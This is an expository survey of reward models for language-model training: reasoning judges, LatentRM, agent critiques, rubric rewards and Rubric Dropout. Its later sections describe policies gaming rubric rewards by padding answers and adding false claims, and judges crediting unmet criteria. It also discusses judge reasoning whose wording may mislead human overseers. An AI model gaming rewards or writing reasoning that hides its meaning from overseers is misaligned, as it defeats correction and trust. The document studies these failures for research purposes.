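Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, give the full objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the chain's probability under the updated judge divided by its probability under the judge that generated it. The clip function limits how much one batch of chains can change the judge. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once a good chain is 20% more likely than before, or a bad chain 20% less likely. The last term is a KL penalty on drift.

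### The reward checks the verdict and not the text

This procedure scores the verdict without checking the reasons. Suppose the salty-sea reply is labeled as breaking the word limit. A chain that contains the correct count of 23 words and ends in rejection gets +1. A chain that contains a count of 31 and ends in rejection also gets +1, and training then makes the whole chain more likely, including the miscount. If a chain contains the correct count but ends in approval, it gets −1, so training discourages the correct count along with the wrong verdict.

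Over thousands of examples, training should still favor careful counting, which leads to the right verdict more often than careless counting does. But training corrects errors only to the extent that they change verdicts. With two replies to choose from, a chain of reasoning with no basis still reaches the right verdict about half the time. The reward would not prevent the reasons from getting worse while the verdicts improved.

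A judge can reach the right verdict through contradictory reasoning, as an example from Mahan and colleagues shows. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One reply names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists three kinds of animal. The untrained judge prefers the longer list because it has more detail. The trained judge correctly prefers the reply with two animals, but its chain first faults that reply for mentioning only two examples, then a few lines later praises it for naming two as the user asked. The method that trained this judge would still treat the chain as a success.

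### Three reasoning judges of 2025

DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and Reward Reasoning Model all use GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts. They differ mainly in what the judge writes and how it learns to write it.

DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, takes a prompt with any number of replies. It first writes its own principles for judging them, then critiques each reply and scores it from 1 to 10. For the salty-sea request, the principles might be following the word limit, scientific accuracy and clarity. A preliminary experiment showed why the model needs training in choosing principles. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, it scored 77.8%. This filter relies on knowing the correct verdicts, so a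 judge couldn't use it on new replies, but the result showed that good principles can improve accuracy.

Training started with imitation of reasoning chains sampled from existing models. The researchers discarded chains with wrong verdicts, along with examples that the model always got right. For some hard examples, they told the model which reply was best and asked it to write a judgement. The model sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks, because it already had the answer. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO, giving a reward of +1 if the best reply got the highest score. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning still raised the average over four benchmarks from 66.1 to 68.7, not far below the full system's 69.9.

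At test time, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same replies repeatedly, with new principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 judgements, the total can range from 32 to 320 instead of 1 to 10, which makes ties rarer. The average result rose to 71.0. Liu and colleagues then trained a scalar reward model to predict from the principles and critiques whether each verdict was right. Counting only the half of the judgements that this model rated highest raised the result to 72.8, above GPT-4o's 71.3. The best version of this reasoning judge therefore relies on an implicit scorer, which gives no reasons for its ratings, to select which judgements to count.

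A scalar reward model with the same base model and compatible training data averaged 68.6, below DeepSeek-GRM. But on the benchmark where answers are verifiably right or wrong, the scalar model scored 66.7, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8, or 63.2 with the filtered vote. This is evidence against the idea that written reasoning helps most with checkable tasks.

In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge takes a prompt and two replies and first classifies the task as "chat" or "reasoning". For a chat task, it writes a rubric (a list of criteria), weights each criterion, explains its choices and compares the replies against the rubric. It writes a rubric for each case instead of using criteria that people wrote in advance. For mathematics, code and other checkable tasks, it solves the problem itself and then compares both replies with its own solution. In both cases, it ends by naming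 the better reply.

Having the judge solve the problem first is a sensible way to catch errors in grade-school arithmetic, but the judge's accuracy then depends on its ability to solve the problem. If its own solution is wrong, it may mark down a correct reply for disagreeing. The method seems unlikely to help with a forty-page proof that the judge couldn't have written.

Chen and colleagues trained some versions of RM-R1 on about 8,700 reasoning chains from stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before reinforcement learning with GRPO. The stronger models were told which reply was preferred and asked to justify the choice, so their chains resembled the label-informed ones that transferred badly in 2024. The researchers worried that imitation would tie the judge to patterns in the training chains, so they added reinforcement learning. Unlike the DeepSeek team,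 they concluded that reinforcement learning falls short without earlier training in reasoning. Other versions started from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, and went straight to GRPO.

The best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model, which had 70 billion parameters. RM-R1's lead came largely from RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect subtle errors without being swayed by style. It scored 91.8% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, where the previous best was 73%. On RewardBench, the scalar model scored about four points higher. Among models with around eight billion parameters, the scalar Skywork-Reward averaged 77.5%, while the two small versions of RM-R1 averaged 73.9% and 69.2%. These judges had different base models and training data, so the figures can't isolate the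 effect of written reasoning.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison. Its judge reads two replies, writes a long chain of reasoning and picks one reply, with no ties allowed. The training data held about 420,000 labelled pairs and no examples of written judgements. The judge learned to judge only through GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. However, the base models had already been trained on reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1, so the judge didn't have to learn to reason from scratch.

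The researchers also trained a version called DirectJudge on the same data, from the same base model, to answer without reasoning. These are the RewardBench results for the 32-billion-parameter models:

| Type of task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 90.4% | 91.2% |

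The overall gain of 0.8 points includes a gain of more than seven points on reasoning tasks and a loss of four on difficult chat. The 7-billion-parameter models had a similar gain on reasoning, from 79.5% to 90.0%, but lost almost five points on safety. If this pattern is general, developers have good grounds to spend the extra compute on written reasoning when judging mathematics, but perhaps not when judging conversation.

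A judge that only compares pairs can still choose among many replies through a knockout tournament. The winner of each comparison goes on to the next round, so 32 replies take 31 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 496. With 32 candidates per problem, the 32-billion-parameter judge used this method to choose a correct solution for 89.8% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. A scalar reward model of similar size chose a correct solution for 56.3% with the same candidates, although the two models again differ in base model and training data.

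### Reasoning written for a scalar scorer

A judge that writes its score as text can give only a limited set of scores, while a scalar head can return any number. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that a scalar scorer reading a judge's chain of reasoning ranked replies much better than the scores in the chain did. Their system, LatentRM, published in July 2026, combines reasoning with scalar scoring.

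A generator network reads a prompt and several replies, then writes a rubric, an evaluation of each reply and a score out of 10 for each. A second network, which starts as a copy of the generator with a linear head, reads all of this. It converts its hidden state just before each written score into a number, and these numbers are used as the rewards instead of the written scores.

CLoud also passed written text to a scalar head, but its text imitated critiques by another model, whether or not they helped the head. LatentRM trains both networks to make the correct ranking as probable as possible. Let $Y$ be the set of replies and $\ell$ their correct ranking. The probability that the system gives to $\ell$ is again a sum over chains, and its logarithm has a lower bound that is easier to work with:

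$$\ln P(\ell\mid x,Y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln P(\ell\mid x,Y,z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the log probability that the scorer assigns to the correct ranking given a chain, averaged over the generator's chains. The scorer computes this probability with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings of more than two replies.

The bound heavily penalizes misleading chains. Suppose the generator writes two chains equally often, and the scorer gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The overall probability is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, but the bound averages the two logarithms, which gives −1.20. The misleading chain accounts for most of that penalty, so training creates strong pressure to eliminate it.

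The generator writes eight chains for each example. The scorer learns from the correct ranking as usual. The generator's reward for each chain is the log probability the scorer gave to the correct ranking, minus the average across all eight. A chain that leads the scorer to give the correct ranking a probability of 80% earns more than one that leads to 60%, whereas a +1 or −1 rule would give both the same reward. Lee and colleagues considered using another model that could see the correct ranking while writing, which is the standard approach for this kind of objective. They rejected it partly because such a model might invent a justification for any label it was given.

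They compared LatentRM with three alternatives, all built on the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data. PPE Correctness, in the last column, tests whether a judge prefers correct answers over incorrect ones when the questions are demanding.

| Judge | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score, no written reasoning | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Written reasoning and written score | 81.3% | 64.0% |
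| Written reasoning and scalar score, trained for separate goals | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Giving the scorer reasoning to read made a large difference on both benchmarks. Training both parts for one goal added 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. Each result comes from a single training run, so gains this small could be chance. Answers from a policy trained with LatentRM as the reward model beat those from a policy trained with the scalar model in 58.5% of comparisons, but beat those from a policy trained with the judge that writes its scores in only 51.5%. Another language model decided the winners.

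The gain in accuracy may come with reasoning that misleads the people who read it. When the written scores ranked the replies wrongly, LatentRM's scorer often still ranked them correctly, and it did so more often than the scorer in the version with separate goals. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scorer uses the reasoning as evidence and doesn't just copy the written scores. They suggest that the generator focuses on informative reasoning because it doesn't have to write correct scores. In these cases, a person who trusted the written scores would have reached the wrong conclusion.

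Suppose the generator writes that the salty-sea reply is "a touch long" and gives it 7.5. The scorer may have learned that "a touch long" nearly always goes with a broken word limit, and return a very low reward. The phrase gives the scorer the information it needs, but the overseer sees only a mild criticism and a decent mark. Training rewards the generator for wording that helps the scorer rank replies correctly, and penalises text that breaks the required format, but the objective has no term for whether the text makes sense to anyone else.

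The reasoning has probably kept its ordinary meaning, because both networks began as the same language model and made only one pass through about 43,000 examples, which left limited room for drift. The scorer's success on unfamiliar benchmarks also suggests that the text has real content. A more direct test would be to give the reasoning to people, or to a language model that had no part in the training, and see whether their rankings improve. The published experiments measure the scorer's accuracy and the trained policy's quality, and neither would reveal whether the reasoning had lost meaning for outside readers.

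### Returning critiques to the policy

In all these systems, the judge's text affects the policy only through the score. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes CLoud and similar models for this, describing their critiques as by-products of the reward rather than suggestions the policy could act on. If the salty-sea policy gets 4 out of 10, it must find out what to change by trial and error, whereas reading "this is 23 words, cut three" would let it fix the fault at once.

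Fan and colleagues tried this in January 2026 with an agent that could search the web, read files and run code. Their judge, Agent-RRM, reads the record of the agent's actions, without access to the correct answer, and writes an analysis, a short critique of the faults and a score between 0 and 1. They trained it first to imitate 28,000 judgements from a larger open model, and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on another 90,000 examples. The agent and the judge both started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

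In the simplest experiment, the agent, with no further training, attempted a task, read the judge's critique and tried again. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.2% on the text questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. The percentages fit a set of 103 questions, so this is a rise from 22 correct answers to 26. On WebWalkerQA, which tests website navigation, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 35.5%. The results include no agent that tried again without a critique, so some of the improvement might come from the second attempt alone.

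The researchers then used the judge's output to train the agent. All the trained agents first learned from a stronger model's successful examples. One then trained with GRPO and received a reward only for correct final answers. Another also received the judge's score, multiplied by 0.3, so that a good attempt with a late mistake would receive a higher reward than a hopeless one. A third received the same combined reward and also read the judge's critiques. During training, it attempted each task, then revised its attempt after reading the critique, and GRPO compared all the initial and revised attempts within one group. At test time, it worked without critiques.

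| Feedback during training | GAIA (text) | WebWalkerQA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 34.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers and judge's scores | 36.9% | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| Correct answers, scores and critiques | 43.7% | 46.2% | 43.0% |

The scores account for most of the gain on xbench, a test of web research, while the critiques account for most of the gain on GAIA. Fan and colleagues report that adding the scores helped on every benchmark, but their figures show a slight fall on GSM8K, from 94.5% to 94.1%. On the two benchmarks where they varied the score's weight, performance levelled off at weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and slipped at 0.5.

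The increase from 36.9% to 43.7% on GAIA is the best evidence here that a policy can learn something from critiques that it doesn't learn from scores, although the difference is seven questions out of 103. The agent that read critiques also learned from two attempts per sample, while the others learned from one. Testing an agent that revised its work after an empty or irrelevant critique would show how much of the improvement came from what the judge wrote rather than from the extra attempt.

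## Supervising through written criteria

A judge trained on labelled examples has to infer from them what makes a reply good, even if it then writes its own rubric, as RM-R1 does. Developers can instead write a general description of a good reply themselves and give it to the judge, a language model that then does the case-by-case judging labellers used to do.

### Editing a sentence instead of relabelling data

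Suppose labellers treated word limits like the one in the salty-sea request as rough guides, and the developer later decides that limits must hold exactly. With a scalar reward model, the developer has to find the affected comparisons, pay people to relabel them and retrain the model. Even then, nobody can tell from the weights whether the model has learned the new rule or just gives short replies higher scores. With a written standard, the developer adds "a reply that exceeds a stated word limit fails", and the judge can apply it to the next reply. Colleagues can also read the sentence and object to it. Either way, a policy trained under the old standard needs more training.

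Anthropic and OpenAI developed early versions of this approach. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a language model compares pairs of outputs against a list of written principles that is the same for every task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces today's rubric rewards back to this list. The model's comparisons replaced human labels about harmlessness, but they were used to train an ordinary scalar reward model, so adding a principle still meant having the language model relabel the data and then retraining the reward model. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024), a judge receives the safety specification and scores the policy's replies directly against it during reinforcement learning. The policy also learns to reason about the specification before it answers.

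### Turning checks into one number

More recent methods use a separate list of criteria for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive. One criterion requires the reply to recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and another requires it to explain why doctors start with only part of the calculated dose.

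Experts can write such lists, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Writing them by hand is slow, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write the criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, using a reference answer for each. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not met. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge also briefly explains each mark, so a judge can use written criteria and written reasoning together.

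The simplest way to combine the marks is a weighted average:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if reply $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. As an example, we can compare the 23-word salty-sea reply with another reply that reads "The sea is salty because whales sweat in it."

| Criterion | Weight | Salty-sea reply | Whale reply |
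|---|---|---|---|
| Explains correctly where the salt comes from | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Uses at most twenty words | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Makes no false claim about its own length | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An overseer can verify all six marks in a minute, but the marks alone don't determine which reply is better. If the first weight is 6, the salty-sea reply wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If it is 4, the whale reply wins by 0.56 to 0.44. The rubric gives no reason why the weight should be 5. It therefore replaces a scalar reward model's unexplained judgement about each reply with an unexplained judgement about the weights, although this judgement is visible and the same for both replies.

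The problem can also occur with reasonable weights. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and manually set the corresponding weights to 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If the three criteria above are essential, important and a pitfall, the whale reply wins by 0.62 to 0.38.

Another version uses no numerical weights. The judge reads the criteria and their labels, then gives the whole reply a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids arbitrary arithmetic, but the overseer can no longer see how the judge weighs the criteria.

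### Does a rubric improve the policy?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version with a single mark did best overall, ahead of the fixed weighted average, which is easier to inspect. It scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy trained on marks out of 10 from a judge without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

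The 31% figure should be discounted somewhat because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers. A policy that had learned to write answers this judge rates highly would also have scored well. The multiple-choice result is smaller but more reliable, since those questions have known answers.

A second experiment compared sources of criteria. The policies trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and answered 1,000 others.

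| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped with or without a reference answer, and a model given a reference answer wrote criteria about as useful as those humans wrote. But a rubric without reference answers did no better than a reference answer alone. Reference answers exist only for questions that somebody can already answer, so the best result may not be achievable on the tasks where scalable oversight matters most.

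The weights mattered little. A policy trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with the full rubric. What looks like the same full-rubric set-up scored 35.9% in the table above, so a difference of a point or two may well be chance. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at writing pitfalls because it requires some idea of how a policy is likely to go wrong.

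One of the method's published examples contains a criterion that is worded backwards. The method words pitfalls so that a reply earns credit for meeting them, as in "avoids misinformation", but the pitfall for the bicarbonate question describes a reply that "does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection. A judge that took this literally would give credit for leaving out the warning. A person who read the criterion would probably catch the mistake, but the medical prompts alone come with about 150,000 criteria, so most go unread even though they are open to inspection.

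### Seventy comparisons instead of millions

A shorter list of criteria would be easier to review. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to extract one from human comparisons without changing any network's weights. They released the method, then called Auto-Rubric, in October 2025.

For each pair of replies, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the human preference. A judge applies them to the same pair. If it picks the wrong reply, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. The method then selects a varied subset from the resulting pool. It converts each criterion to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the set $R$ with the highest coding rate:

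$$C(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the criteria's number lists, $|R|$ is the number of criteria in the set, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, here 0.5. If every list has Euclidean length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The method works through the comparisons in batches of ten and stops when new batches no longer raise the rate. It stopped after 70 comparisons, with about 60 criteria, which a model then grouped under five headings, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the user's requirements.

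Xie and colleagues claim that judges with these rubrics outperform fully trained reward models. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, which scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2 with the rubric. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. They describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. Their full results make the claim look much weaker:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
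|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, extracted rubric | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rubric | 43.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, extracted rubric | 45.4% | 61.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Qwen3-8B without any rubric already matched the trained Qwen model on average, so the 70 comparisons account for less than three points. The rest comes from Qwen3-8B's earlier training and its written reasoning. It also had ten votes per question on RewardBench 2. For Llama-3.1-8B, which started as a weaker judge, the rubric added about two points and conventional training added more than thirty. The trained Llama model also had a higher average than every rubric-guided judge in the study, including a 235-billion-parameter model that reached 89.3%.

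So a short rubric can bring out judgement that a model already has with few resources, but it doesn't replace training where that judgement is missing. Xie and colleagues say much the same in their limitations, where they call the method a performance multiplier.

The rubric did have an advantage in policy training, which benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. Xie and colleagues used their judge to label comparisons and trained a policy on them with direct preference optimisation. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy won 54.2% of its comparisons with a reference model, and 57.0% after correcting for style and length. A policy trained with Skywork's labels won 55.1%, but only 50.3% after the correction. The rubric includes conciseness, which may be why its policy relied less on long answers. However, the Skywork figures come from an earlier paper by another group,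 so the policies may differ in more than their judges.

### What the list leaves out

Conciseness helped because a model had included it in the list of criteria. The main objection to rubric rewards is that a policy can satisfy every listed criterion while unlisted qualities get worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions and distinguished two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. The judge might credit criteria that the reply doesn't meet, or it might correctly apply a rubric that is incomplete. To detect the first fault, they had three of the strongest models available, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, check the training judge's marks.

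With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the first fault was severe. In training on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit early on, and 65% by the end. The judge often gave credit when a reply met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or when it only hinted at a required claim. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

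The second fault remained even with the better judge. The same three strong models compared the trained policy's medical answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

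The content of the rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to avoiding faults or getting facts right. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. One training rubric, for a question about the childhood injury nursemaid's elbow, requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. A policy can meet such criteria by writing more, and the answers did grow longer and include more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

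They found the rubric's faults by asking for the kind of overall judgement that rubrics are supposed to replace. The judges without a rubric could also be wrong, for instance by undervaluing thorough medical advice. But the same models judged both comparisons, so weaker judges can't explain the reversal.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) is more favourable to rubrics. It reports that rubric rewards substantially reduce overoptimisation when the criteria distinguish excellent replies from merely good ones. The two findings are compatible, because a rubric can be harder to exploit than another reward and still leave a policy worse than it was before training.

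### Leaving out criteria at random

In September 2026, Scale Labs, the research group at the data company Scale AI, presented Rubric Dropout, which it described as a one-line fix for the problem. In the paper *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) began by reproducing the problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard, which has different prompts and criteria from the training data. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

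Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step. All the replies to a prompt are scored against the same reduced list, since GRPO compares them with one another. The dropout is meant to stop a policy from relying on a trick, such as a standard set of headings, by repeatedly removing the criterion that the trick satisfies.

The mathematics is less obvious than the idea. Let $u$ be a reply's lead over the average of its group under the full rubric, $\delta_k$ its lead on criterion $k$, and $f$ the fraction of criteria removed. If the method removes each criterion independently, the lead under the reduced list, $\tilde u$, has this mean and variance before GRPO's final scaling:

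$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{Var}[\tilde u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

The trick is therefore still rewarded on average, in the same proportion as everything else, but its reward is noisier. Suppose two replies each lead their group by 1, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If half the criteria are removed at random, both leads average 0.5, but the first is always either 0 or 1, while the second typically stays within about 0.16 of the average. Noisy rewards slow learning, so the policy should pick up single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

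These are the average gold scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy | Questions | No dropout | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B | Scientific | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B | Scientific | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B | Scientific | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

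No dropout run did worse than the run without it, and the gains on scientific questions are fairly large. But nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one, the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1%, which eliminates the three-point gain in the table, the largest they report for medical questions.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If two criteria state the same requirement and each is removed independently with a 50% chance, both are removed only 25% of the time. In the other cases, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the trick. Removing them as a block raises the chance that both are removed to 50%. Block Dropout beat the ordinary version in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest difference again depends on which of the repeated medical runs are compared.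 It uses the later run of each version, and with the earlier runs, Block Dropout would have lost by 1.1 points.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On scientific questions, the 8B policy had lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. Stopping early would have worked better, since the policy without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average of the best dropout run. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because the gold judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

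Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes less compute. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write replies, and measure how much less likely those replies would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the strong models' rubric scores peaked. Because those scores depend on the rubric, the gap can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric.

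Dropout has the same limitation, because it changes how often each criterion counts but can't add one that nobody wrote. The gains on new criteria suggest that the policies kept some quality beyond their training lists. But HealthBench also gives about three-quarters of its weight to what a reply contains, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count, so it would do little to penalize padding. A more informative test would ask judges without a rubric whether they prefer the dropout policy to the original model, but Yang and colleagues don't report one. Researchers at Scale AI led the work on *Rubrics as Rewards*, on the objection and on the reply, so a test by an outside group would be especially useful.

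### A known standard and an unknown verdict

Written criteria do solve one oversight problem, which is how to state the standard. People can debate a rubric before training begins and change it afterwards without understanding any particular output. A mathematician could write "every step follows from earlier steps or from a known theorem" as a criterion for the forty-page proof without reading it.

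The judge still has to decide whether the proof meets that criterion. If it marks the criterion as met, a person who can't follow the proof can't check that verdict. With medical answers, experts can test the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three strong models with human graders and found that the models agreed with the humans about as well as humans agree with one another. That comparison is impossible for outputs that no person can grade, so the only evidence that the judge is reliable on them is good agreement with humans on easier outputs.

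## Accuracy gained and computation spent

Most comparisons of static accuracy between implicit scoring and written reasoning rely on three benchmarks.

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of replies, nearly half of them about mathematics or code. The rest cover chat and safety, and some of the chat pairs include a bad reply designed to look good. The safety pairs test whether a judge prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous and an answer when it only sounds dangerous. Several judges now score above 90%, so the benchmark no longer separates the best ones well.

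RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors, also varies the style of the replies. The correct reply has the more elaborate style on the easy level, and the wrong reply does on the hard level. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collects results from many judges. One of them, INF-ORM, a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1% on RewardBench and 91.8% on the easy level of RM-Bench, but only 44.8% on the hard level, which is worse than guessing.

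JudgeBench uses hard questions with objectively right answers, so its labels don't depend on taste. Half of its 620 response pairs answer college-level multiple-choice questions in fields such as physics, chemistry and law. The rest cover competition mathematics, contest programming and reasoning problems.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

The cleanest way to find out what written reasoning adds is to test the same model with and without it. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models allow this because they can reason at length before answering or answer more directly. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three of these models judge the same pairs in both modes.

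| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens used with reasoning on, relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
| 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |

Reasoning helped at every size, but it wasn't always the best use of computation. The smallest model with reasoning still did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model without it. Each token takes a little more than twice as much computation in the larger model, but reasoning made the smaller one use 19 times as many tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model, however, turning on reasoning added 4.5 points, while doubling the size to eight billion without reasoning added only 0.2.

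The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, and small or in some cases negative in safety and knowledge. One JudgeBench example depends on how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The correct count is eight, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contributes a second factor. With reasoning off, the judge preferred a reply that miscounted the contribution of 49, because that reply's explanation was more detailed. With reasoning on, the judge worked out the count and chose the other reply.

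In an easier pair, one reply attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both modes chose the correct reply, so the extra reasoning did not improve the result.

Reasoning made the judgement worse on a medical multiple-choice question about testing the senses. The judge without reasoning correctly chose the reply that settled on option D. The judge with reasoning decided that the question was mainly about vibration and a 128 Hz tuning fork, which pointed to option I, and picked the wrong reply. Zhang and colleagues describe this as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. The error may also come from a lack of knowledge, since a judge that doesn't know the medical fact can't derive it by writing more. The judge without reasoning hardly had better grounds for its choice. It praised the reply for being more detailed and for committing to a single answer.

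Even in the "reasoning off" mode, the prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict. The experiment therefore compares a lot of writing with a little, not with none, and doesn't measure how much the short explanation contributed.

### Three ways to count the cost

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on RewardBench, in which reasoning added much less computation. The researchers showed each pair of replies in both orders, so that a judge couldn't gain by favoring the first. Their "reasoning" category consists of mathematics and code.

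| Category | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on | Computation for 4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Difficult chat | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 65.8% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

The two papers' results mostly agree, although their titles differ in tone. Accuracy on mathematics and code rose by about 20 points, while accuracy on safety rose little. Accuracy on difficult chat also rose a lot here. Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning took 1.3 to 2.9 times the computation, although their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 4.3 times as much on the reasoning category. That model stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning.

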